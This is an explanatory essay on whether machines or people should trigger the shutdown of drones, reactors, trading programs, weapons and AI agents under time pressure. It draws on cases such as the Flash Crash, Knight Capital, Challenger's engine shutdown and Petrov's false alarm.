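# Shutting down autonomous systems under stress: should a machine or a person pull the trigger?

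## Shutdown triggers and the time available to use them

A shutdown trigger is the machine rule, the person, or the combination of both that determines when a running system must stop. The choice matters for autonomous weapons, driverless vehicles, trading programs and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision), because any of these can go wrong faster than the people in charge can follow.

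On 11 December 2025, a company was testing a fixed-wing drone over the Salisbury Plain Training Area in southern England. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the drone flew out through its geofence, the electronic boundary meant to keep it inside the test area. The crew tried and failed to regain control of its navigation. They confirmed that it had not strayed over a populated area before the operator ended the flight. The drone fell vertically to the ground, injuring nobody. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a short report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), bases this account on a form the pilot submitted.

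A program could have cut the motors as soon as the drone crossed the boundary. This would have been faster than the operator's check, but it would have dropped the drone on whatever was below. The program would also have needed its own source of position data, because the fault that carried the drone through the geofence was in the navigation module. The operator had time to check that day, but if a village had been a few seconds ahead, the same check might have used up the last chance to stop the drone. When a system has to stop quickly and information is poor, should an automatic trigger stop it, or should a person decide?

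### The steps of a shutdown

In a shutdown, something senses the danger, a person or a program decides to stop, equipment carries out the decision, the system reaches a safe state, and someone later restarts it. Nuclear engineers use separate equipment for some of these steps. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026), a draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines a "protection system", which senses an abnormal condition and initiates a response, separately from the "safety actuation system", which performs it. Separating the steps is also useful for systems other than reactors, because each step fails in a different way.

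Sensing fails when the data are wrong or missing. On Salisbury Plain, the navigation module could not switch to another source such as GPS, and the company later added a clear alert for bad position data to the pilot's display. The problem is harder in rocket launches. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for launch companies, identifies the loss of all tracking data as a difficult case. The rocket may be flying normally with a faulty transmitter, it may be veering off course, or it may have already broken up, in which case an abort would change nothing. The safety staff cannot tell which has happened when they have to decide whether to abort.

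The decision goes wrong when a person misjudges the danger or a programmed rule does not fit the situation. AAIB (2026) lists a minor incident in which a drone searching for a missing person at night began returning automatically because its battery was low. Someone cancelled the return and flew on by hand, and the drone later collided with something. Such entries rest largely on the operators' own accounts, and the investigators do not vouch for them, so this one illustrates a kind of error but does not show how common it is.

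The clearest failure of the acting step happened at Goodwood Aerodrome in Sussex on 4 July 2019, during a drone demonstration for about 200 guests. Just over a minute into the demonstration, the pilot realised he had lost control of the 95 kg drone and immediately told the colleague who held the kill switch. The colleague tried to use it, but nothing happened. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights bound for Gatwick wait to land, and fell some four and a half minutes later, about 40 metres from occupied houses. According to AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the pilot said the kill switch had passed its test before the flight. But its radio link ran in only one direction, so the crew couldn't tell that the connection was lost until they tried to use the switch. The builders had also wired the switch so that the motors would keep running if the switch lost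 power.

"Human control" includes both the power to stop a system and the decision to use that power. The crew at Goodwood immediately made the right decision but had no power to stop the system, while the operator on Salisbury Plain had that power but held off using it. Much of the argument over machine and human triggers concerns only the decision, but neither a machine nor a person can stop the system with a kill switch that doesn't work.

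A safe state is the condition, chosen to do the least harm, into which a shutdown puts the system. It is often not the same as "off", since a drone that cuts its motors in the air will fall. When a ground station at Lydd airport in Kent lost power in February 2025, the drone it controlled stopped receiving its operator's signals, a state called lost link. AAIB reported that the drone flew a holding pattern until the crew had set up emergency communications and could fly it home. In a reactor, part of the plant has to keep working after the chain reaction stops, because ONR's definition of a stable, safe state includes adequate removal of heat. The FAA's rule for rockets is that an abort should never expose the public to more risk than continued flight would. Somebody has to choose the safe state in advance, and the choice can turn out to be wrong for the place and moment in which the system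 stops.

Restarting a system after a shutdown gets less attention than it should. Restarting too early brings the danger back, but people become reluctant to stop the system at all if restarting it is slow and expensive. The Salisbury Plain company recovered the wreckage and traced the fault to the navigation module, but could not tell whether the cause was hardware or software. It added fall-back logic and ordered a staged return to flight.

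### Stress and the two errors

"Stress" can mean pressure on the operator from danger, overload or lack of time. It can also mean conditions outside what nuclear engineers call the design basis, the range the system was designed to handle. Operator stress makes a human trigger less reliable. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for nuclear inspectors, assumes that operators are most likely to err immediately after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening. Conditions outside the design basis make an automatic trigger less reliable, because its designers wrote its rule in advance for dangers they foresaw.

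Expected and unexpected kinds of stress tend to arrive together, so it is hard to leave the expected emergencies to machines and the unexpected ones to people. People will not have foreseen the unexpected ones either. ONR tells its inspectors to treat claims of early operator action in a severe accident "with considerable caution", since the operators will have met such events only in exercises and in simulators with limited models.

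A trigger can fail in two ways. A false trip, which nuclear engineers also call a "spurious trip", is a shutdown that no danger warranted. A missed trip is a failure to shut down, or to shut down in time, when a danger did warrant it. Goodwood was a missed trip, although the people involved made no mistake in deciding.

In a factory, a false trip (a shutdown when there is no real danger) may do less harm than a missed danger, but in the air it can cause an accident. On 25 March 2025, a delivery-type drone was approaching to land near a hospital in Coventry when it came within range of a second controller, the safety pilot's, which had been set to "disarm" since before take-off. AAIB (2025) found that this setting, together with a software bug, cut the power to the motors, and that the same shutdown disabled the emergency parachute. The drone fell from 60 metres into woodland. Designers cannot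 eliminate both kinds of error by adjusting the threshold, because a more sensitive threshold generally catches more real dangers but also causes more false trips.

### The time condition

Whether a trigger can work at all depends on a simple sum:

sensing time + decision time + action time < time budget

The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. Action time ends when the system stops being dangerous, not when someone presses a button. For a rocket, that may be when its thrust reaches zero.

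In an invented case, a driverless truck in a quarry begins to drift towards an edge and must stop within 8 seconds of the first detectable sign to avoid going over. The sensors take 0.5 seconds to register the drift, and the brakes take 2 seconds to stop the truck, which leaves 8 − 0.5 − 2 = 5.5 seconds for the decision. A supervisor who is already watching this one truck, with a single alarm and a single button, might decide in time. A supervisor with a dozen trucks who must first work out which alarm is real probably would not. An automatic trigger would use a tiny part of the 5.5 seconds, and its designer could use some of the rest for a second sensor reading to guard against a false trip.

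If the time budget is only 0.5 seconds, sensing alone uses all of it and the brakes need four times as long, so neither a human nor an automatic trigger can save the truck. Preventing the accident would require a lower speed, a wider margin from the edge, or a sensor that detects the drift sooner. An automatic trigger helps with a budget this short only if the equipment is also fast. If a trading program's orders pass through a gateway that can detect a fault and block them in a total of 0.1 seconds, 0.4 seconds remain for the decision, which is ample time for a program to compare a number with a limit but too little for a person to read and weigh a message.

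If 20 minutes are available, the truck's sensors and brakes still take only 2.5 seconds, so a person has almost the whole period to look at the cameras, ring a colleague and decide. Even with that much time, a machine would normally trigger the shutdown in a British nuclear plant, because ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for fast-acting faults, which it defines as those that develop in less than about 30 minutes.

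ONR's guidance sets out the reasoning as a timeline. The plant first needs protection at T0, and an indication of this reaches the operator at T1. The operator must then detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out before T3, the last moment at which the safety system can start and still do its job. The plant reaches its safe state later, at T4. A safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, should ordinarily not depend on any operator action in the 30 minutes after T1. The 30 minutes is a design principle, meant to keep safety from depending on people when they are most prone to error. ONR says it did not derive the figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR is now revising the wider principles behind the rule, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December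 2026 as the expected date of the final text.

It is doubtful how far the half-hour applies beyond reactors, and ONR itself allows exceptions. Its example is a crane driver, who is already engaged in the task, faces few possible faults, sees them clearly and always has the same remedy, which is to stop. A drone pilot with one aircraft in view is in a similar position. Supervising an AI agent could resemble either crane driving or reactor operation, depending on the fault. If the agent is plainly deleting the wrong files, the person watching needs only one command. But if the person must work out from thousands of ordinary-looking actions whether the agent is doing something harmful, the diagnosis may be as hard as any in a reactor control room, leaving less of the 20 minutes in which to act.

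Decision time is also the least predictable term in the sum. The FAA says that hardware delays in a rocket abort are typically under a second, and that when a person is in the loop, the human delay is usually the largest part of the total and has "significant uncertainty". Safety officers take longer when the rocket had looked normal before it failed. Some train to abort before the rocket crosses a limit, which makes their effective delay negative. A designer who relies on a human trigger therefore has to meet the time condition for a slow response rather than an average one.

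The FAA's method for a rocket that loses its tracking data is to calculate in advance how long to wait before aborting the flight. When the data stop, a countdown begins, and its length depends on the rocket's state at that moment. If the countdown reaches zero, the flight is aborted. It should be long enough to outlast ordinary gaps in the data but short enough to end before the rocket could reach a place where it endangers people.

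### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Researchers divide this range more finely, into levels of automation. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, but a supervised system carries on, so its supervisor is a human trigger and has to meet the time condition.

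Labels such as "human in the loop" don't specify which action the person approves. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that can carry out the rest of an attack independently once a person has selected the target. Having a person choose the target doesn't mean anyone can call off the strike a second before impact.

Official policy is similarly open to interpretation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it excludes many AI agents. Its text may also change, because a presidential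 memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that would curtail human judgment over force.

### Four positions

Some argue that a machine should stop the system whenever a measured condition is met, because people under pressure are too slow or too easily confused. Others argue that a person should order the stop, because only a person can judge whether stopping at that place and moment would do more harm than continuing. A third group would divide the decision, for instance by letting the machine stop the system unless a person cancels within a set time, or by following ONR's rule that operators may start a safety system early but may not undo its correct action. A fourth group would keep the system running, perhaps in a reduced form, when stopping would be more dangerous.

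The disagreement is partly about whether people or machines make better shutdown decisions. Evidence that people decide badly under stress supports an automatic trigger only if automatic triggers do better in the same conditions, including those their designers did not foresee. The disagreement is also about the system being stopped, including whether it has a safe state and what harm a false trip would do, such as deaths, financial losses or a lost battle. A trigger protects nobody if its users disconnect it, so the choice also depends on which arrangement soldiers, companies and operators will accept.

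## The case for an automatic trigger

Supporters of an automatic trigger argue that some harm is complete before a person can notice it, so a stop that depends on a person will come too late. They also argue that when people do have time to notice, a rule they wrote in calm conditions will usually work better than a choice they make in a panic.

Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where programs trade faster than anyone can follow. Exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices cross a threshold. Some military writers now want similar devices for autonomous weapons, so it matters how well circuit breakers have worked in markets and how closely a battle resembles a market.

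### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the event. At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this program did it in 20 minutes.

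High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in about the same time, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

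At 2:45:28, an automatic trigger at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited this with bringing buyers back. CME's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes.

A person would have struggled to do the same. The last and steepest part of the fall took 15 seconds, and in that time a supervisor would have had to notice it, rule out a data error and order the pause. But the price had been falling fast since 2:41, so someone ready to act on an early warning would have had about four minutes.

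A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, and CME had an interest in praising its own equipment. The regulators' account partly supports CME's view, since selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, which suggests that the market's main problem had been a lack of buyers. FIA, a futures industry association, reported CFTC figures showing that the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, but that there were far fewer orders behind them than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

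In the share market, automatic pauses seem to have made things worse that same afternoon. Many trading firms ran programs that stopped when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff worried about faulty data or a catastrophe they had not yet heard of, and many firms cut back their trading or withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving, but there were few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only prices left were placeholders that dealers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The firms' triggers had removed buyers while sellers kept trading, unlike CME's trigger, which paused both.

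### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, which an earlier change had disconnected from the count it used to detect when an order was complete. When the market opened, that server received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of its own. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million.

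From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the disused function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

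An automatic limit would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, or $6.65 billion in all. If that total had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have increased by nearly $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit within the first second. A program that compared the account with its limit before sending each order could have blocked further orders. One of Knight's trading groups already automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses grew too large. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls that blocked orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

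Knight's loss supports making a rule in advance more than it supports the claim that people are always too slow. Its staff had 45 minutes, long enough to disconnect a program, but they had no instructions on when to do it, and the SEC faulted Knight for that as well. With a standing order to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards, staff might have saved most of the money without an automatic trigger. The automatic limit would still have been safer, because it would not have depended on anyone noticing that the account had passed a limit the screen didn't show.

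### How market circuit breakers work

US exchanges use a market-wide circuit breaker that compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and if the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Neither threshold stops trading after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day at any hour.

The New York Stock Exchange introduced the first version of the market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. In May 2010 its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the fall in the Flash Crash was slightly smaller. The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), testified that the Dow was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. and lost a further 5.49% in the next five minutes. Trading did not halt across the market, although prices in some individual stocks no longer made sense.

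Regulators therefore added triggers for single stocks. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported the SEC's first proposal, a pause whenever a stock moved 10% or more in five minutes. Its later replacement, limit up-limit down, sets a band around a stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. The band is generally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very low-priced shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. The band alone can block a single mistaken order. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait helps avoid unnecessary pauses by giving brief imbalances time to clear.

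The market-wide breaker had its hardest test in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared at the SEC's request, covers four halts that month. On each of those days the index fell to the 7% threshold but did not reach the 13% threshold. This is what one would expect if the halts calmed traders, but nobody can observe how the index would have moved without them.

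### Breakers that misfired

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with two thresholds set close together. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended the day. The market hit both on the first day. On 7 January the fall reached 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, and 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed. Investors had good reason to rush, because anyone still holding shares at the second threshold would have to keep them overnight. Economists call this pull towards a threshold the magnet effect. China's securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

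The American failure of 24 August 2015 was different. During a steep fall at the opening, the single-stock bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 stocks and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves, and dealers work out their prices from the shares they hold. Because many of those shares were not trading normally, dealers could not be sure what a fund was worth, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings. Many paused again after reopening. Each pause followed the rule, but together the pauses removed information that traders needed to restart the market.

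US exchanges and regulators responded mainly by changing how trading restarts. Other exchanges must now wait until the exchange that lists a stock has reopened it, and that exchange widens the range of permitted prices in steps if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price. In both countries the equipment had worked as its designers intended. Chinese officials had also written their rule in advance, without the pressure of a panic, but it was still a bad rule. Writing a rule in calm conditions gives people time to think, but they may still not foresee how others will react to it.

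### Flash war and the battlefield breaker

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has also worked at the Pentagon, extends the comparison from markets to war in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He judges an autonomous system partly by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person could correct it. That harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between failure and correction. In the worst case, a faulty weapon would keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon of the same type might have the same fault.

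Speed on both sides could make this worse. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre argued that each military has to go faster to keep up with its opponents. He asked whether this might produce a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. In a 2018 essay for Foreign Policy, he pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no equivalent.

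Scharre only partly supports an automatic trigger. In 2016 he recommended keeping a human in the loop as a fail-safe where possible, but the summary of his interview with Rodriguez lists circuit breakers as vital.

In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton go further and doubt that human oversight would prevent a flash war. Suppose an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes to answer could not verify the report and would probably take the system's advice. Each side might also have good reason to escalate, just as each investor in a falling market has reason to sell, even though they all do worse if everyone sells.

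Their solution begins with an "escalation metric", a measure of how intense the fighting has become. It might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require states to build a breaker based on this metric into all their military AI systems. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action across autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise commanders. Intelligence and surveillance sensors would keep running so commanders could use the pause to find out what was happening.

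Their account of the Flash Crash has weaknesses. They write that the Dow fell by more than 9% in five minutes, but according to Schapiro's figures, more than a third of that fall came before those five minutes. They also name high-frequency trading programs as the main drivers of the crash, but *The Flash Crash*, a study based on records of E-Mini trading, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The cause matters to the military argument because the crash is a fair model for a flash war if programs drove the market down by reacting to one another. The resemblance is weaker if the underlying problem was a shortage of buyers, since nothing in a battle corresponds to buyers returning at a lower price.

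### How a battle differs from a market

An exchange can stop everyone because all its trades pass through its own computers. Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that nobody has this power in a battle, so they turn to a treaty. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that states can cooperate on such things. Inspectors can look for chemicals and factories, but an army could rewrite its circuit breaker's software after the inspectors left. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* noted in December 2025 that no global agreement regulates military AI.

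Without a common authority, a breaker might stop only one side. Each army would have its own estimate of the enemy's numbers and movements, and the proposal does not specify whose estimate the breaker would use. If only one army's systems paused, the outcome could resemble the share market in 2010, when some firms stopped trading and left the market to those that continued. An enemy might also fake an escalation to trip the breaker. Defense One (2015), which also recommended circuit breakers as a model for autonomous weapons, warned that adversaries would try to hack, spoof and jam such systems, and that designers can protect them only against known risks.

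An aggressor could also stay below the threshold. Suppose the breaker trips when the number of combatants doubles within an hour. An attacker who adds 50% each hour never trips it, but after four hours has about five times the original force (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). The single-stock price bands have the same weakness, because a slow fall also lowers the five-minute average. The market-wide breaker avoids this by measuring from the previous day's close. A treaty could likewise measure from a fixed starting point, but then a long, stable war would trip the breaker just because it had grown since it began.

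Brown, Gould and Hamilton anticipate part of this objection. They would design the metric to register subtler kinds of aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept the risk of short-term tactical defeats for a defender in order to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. But letting defenders respond is hard to reconcile with the breaker's purpose, since both sides in a border clash commonly say they are defending themselves. If each side's systems may answer the other's last move, the cycle the breaker was meant to interrupt can continue.

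A false trip also does far more harm in war. Pausing a market is fairly safe because people only have to wait to trade, and exchanges can cancel the worst mistakes afterwards, as they did in 2010. But pausing a weapon is safe only if nobody is attacking the people it protects. This makes it much harder to choose a sensitive threshold, even if both sides install the breaker honestly.

Only some conflicts force decisions at machine speed. A flash war is most likely where weapons take effect almost at once and the pace depends on how fast each side decides, as in cyber operations or fighting at very short range. A long-range nuclear missile takes around half an hour to arrive, and a state that responds sooner than it has to gains little and risks acting on a false alarm. Better sensors and more time to check the warning would help it more than a faster trigger. The two kinds of conflict can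 still overlap. For instance, a fast exchange of cyberattacks could spread into a nuclear command network, and the other side could mistake it for the start of a first strike.

A state could limit its own weapons without waiting for a treaty, for example by capping the number of attacks that a group of autonomous weapons may make before a person renews their permission. Such a cap resembles the order limit that Knight lacked, and it would stop Scharre's faulty weapon from firing until its ammunition is gone. Two armies' systems could still provoke each other, but the cap would limit what one army's systems could do before a person checked. Soldiers might reach the cap during a real attack, so its level would matter a great deal.

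Companies that run AI agents are better placed than armies to use an automatic trigger, because a company can pause all its agents together, much as an exchange pauses its traders. Spending, deleted files and outgoing messages are also easy to count, so a program can check them against a limit. But some harm doesn't show up in a count. A limit of 100 deleted files would stop an agent wiping a disk, but not one that sent a single confidential file to the wrong person.

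## The case for a human decision

A person reading the agent's outgoing messages might catch the confidential file that a count of deletions missed, because they would know what the file was and who was supposed to have it. Supporters of a human trigger argue more generally that people can notice when a situation isn't one a rule was written for, and can weigh things that no sensor measures, such as an enemy's aims. They add that a person, unlike a program, can be held responsible for a decision.

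### Human judgement in the laws of war

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies this reasoning to weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

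The ICRC thinks such a profile cannot fully capture the judgements the law requires. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and they must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent during an attack that the attack would break either rule, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The bus may look the same to a sensor throughout, but it is a lawful target only part of the time.

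The ICRC derives something close to a human trigger from the duty to cancel. It says designers should let the user monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. According to ICRC (2019), such a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or control. If a weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, the ICRC says the law may require the attacker to choose a different weapon. Supporters of an automatic trigger would instead fit a faster trigger.

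The ICRC doesn't oppose automatic shutdown, however. It wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where supervision is not feasible, and objects only that such a device isn't enough to satisfy the duty to take precautions. Its main demand, which states have not yet made binding, is that people control the use of force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported in November that states had agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

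Tshilidzi Marwala worries more about whole crises than single strikes. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, he imagines an AI system that estimates a 70% chance of aggression by another state and adopts a defensive stance. The other state's AI takes this as a sign of imminent attack and reacts, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Marwala proposes a "human buffer" of people who approve or supervise the important steps so that the exchange can't escalate automatically. He would also limit how quickly the models can retrain without human oversight.

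The buffer slows an escalation only if forces cannot go on alert until a human official approves. Brown, Gould and Hamilton objected that a commander with only minutes could not verify a warning, and Marwala's proposal would in effect give the commander more time. But that is possible only where a state can safely wait, and Marwala accepts that a three-second delay can be critical against a hypersonic missile or a cyberattack.

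### A healthy engine shuts down

On 29 July 1985, the space shuttle Challenger lifted off on flight STS-51-F. An overheated fuel pump could make one of its three main engines explode. Each engine therefore had two sensors that measured the pump's temperature and a computer that shut the engine down above a limit called the redline. The sensors were thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with heat. The computer ignored implausibly high readings because they suggested a broken wire, but it could not detect a gradually failing wire whose readings were above the redline and still plausible.

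According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one sensor on engine 1 apparently failed 221 seconds after lift-off. The other sensor's reading was already drifting, and it crossed the redline at 343 seconds. The computer shut down the engine, although the engine's other readings were satisfactory.

NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the Johnson Space Center's staff newspaper, describes what happened next. The shuttle's system automatically switched off the temperature limits on the two remaining engines, so that another bad sensor could not shut one down. At about seven minutes, Challenger could now reach a runway in Europe on one engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller who monitored the engines, then had the limits switched back on. Losing a second engine had become less dangerous, so protection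 against an explosion was again worth the risk of a false shutdown.

That changed about a minute later, when Challenger passed the point at which it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Almost immediately, a sensor on engine 3 began to fail. Howard called "limits to inhibit", the flight director repeated it, and Mission Control radioed the instruction to the crew. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned and completed its mission.

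Howard had the same temperature readings as the computer, but she also knew that three of the six sensors had failed and that the engines otherwise looked normal, so another bad sensor was more likely than another hot pump. She knew too that the shuttle now had to reach orbit and needed both engines to do it. In little more than a minute, the controllers twice changed their view of how much harm a false trip would do, while the computer's rule gave it the same weight throughout.

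It is less clear that Howard prevented a disaster. Tom Holloway, who headed NASA's Flight Director Office, said it was very hard to know whether the sensor would have shut engine 3 down. The mission report gives some reason to doubt it: the engine's other sensor stayed within its limits, and the failing sensor's readings left the believable range about three seconds after crossing the redline. Her decision was also risky. With the limits inhibited, somebody on the ground would have had to spot a real overheating pump before it exploded, and the newspaper article called this a gamble.

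The flight is weaker evidence that people cope well with the unforeseen. These sensors had failed on earlier flights, and the system already had a rule for inhibiting the limits after a first shutdown. Three days before the launch, the team had practised a very similar engine failure in a simulator. Howard was a well-prepared specialist who made a good decision with a whole team watching one vehicle, and few people who supervise drones or AI agents have that much help. Howard's decision kept an engine running, so it supports letting people block a false trip, but it doesn't show that people should replace the automatic trigger, since a pump that was really overheating might have exploded before anyone reacted.

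### Petrov's false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. A siren sounded and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. The system soon reported four more and rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

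In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said that at first he couldn't move. His instructions were to rely on the computer readouts and report a strike to the military and political leadership. Instead, he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He had to wait 23 minutes to be sure no missiles were coming.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. As WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) explains, his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so a handful of missiles seemed strange, and he didn't completely trust the fairly new system. Radar operators told him they could see nothing, although under his instructions their reports were not supposed to affect his decision. He was also suspicious because the warning had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a real one could have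 done so in those circumstances.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and its leaders would most likely have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before they fired. The computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov would have assessed it. Petrov still made the right call under great pressure, and he could not have known how his superiors would respond to a confirmed attack.

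Petrov was deciding whether to pass on a warning that could have led to an attack, so his hesitation delayed the use of force. But a supervisor who hesitated for a few seconds before shutting down a driverless truck heading for a quarry edge would lose the truck. Petrov's case therefore supports requiring a person's approval before a weapon fires much more than it supports relying on a person to stop a weapon that is already attacking.

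### Situations the rule does not fit

An automatic trigger treats a measurement as a sign of danger. On Challenger, a high reading was meant to indicate a hot pump, and at Petrov's post, a satellite signal was meant to indicate a missile. When the measurement becomes unreliable, the trigger still acts on it, but a person who knows something else about the situation may realise that it shouldn't.

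Some of that knowledge could go into a better rule. A designer could require the satellites and the radar to agree before the system declared an attack, or could have the engine computer check a pump's temperature against other signs of overheating. To that extent, the two cases support better automatic triggers as much as human ones. It is much harder to program Petrov's thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He drew on a general understanding of what wars are for, and designers would have to guess in advance which of countless such facts might matter. They can add the relevant fact after each surprise, but the harm may already have happened.

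A fixed limit can also stop an AI agent that should be allowed to continue. Suppose a company automatically stops any agent that sends more than 1,000 e-mails in an hour. During a safety recall, an agent may need to write to 20,000 customers. A supervisor who knows about the recall would let it continue, but the limit would delay an urgent warning.

But people can also use background knowledge to explain away a real danger. If the United States had opened an attack by firing a few missiles at Soviet command posts, Petrov's point about the small number would have seemed just as persuasive, but it would have been wrong. The supervisor who knows about the recall might likewise let an agent keep running while it sent customers the wrong instructions. Letting people depart from a rule is valuable only if they usually do so at the right times.

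### Famous saves

The cases of Petrov and Howard can't show how often people decide correctly, because they became famous for turning out well. Suppose a control room receives 110 alarms, 100 of them real and 10 false. The operators correctly dismiss 8 of the false alarms but also dismiss 5 of the real ones. Anyone who collected only the successes would find the eight cases in which people knew better than the machine and miss the five in which they were wrong.

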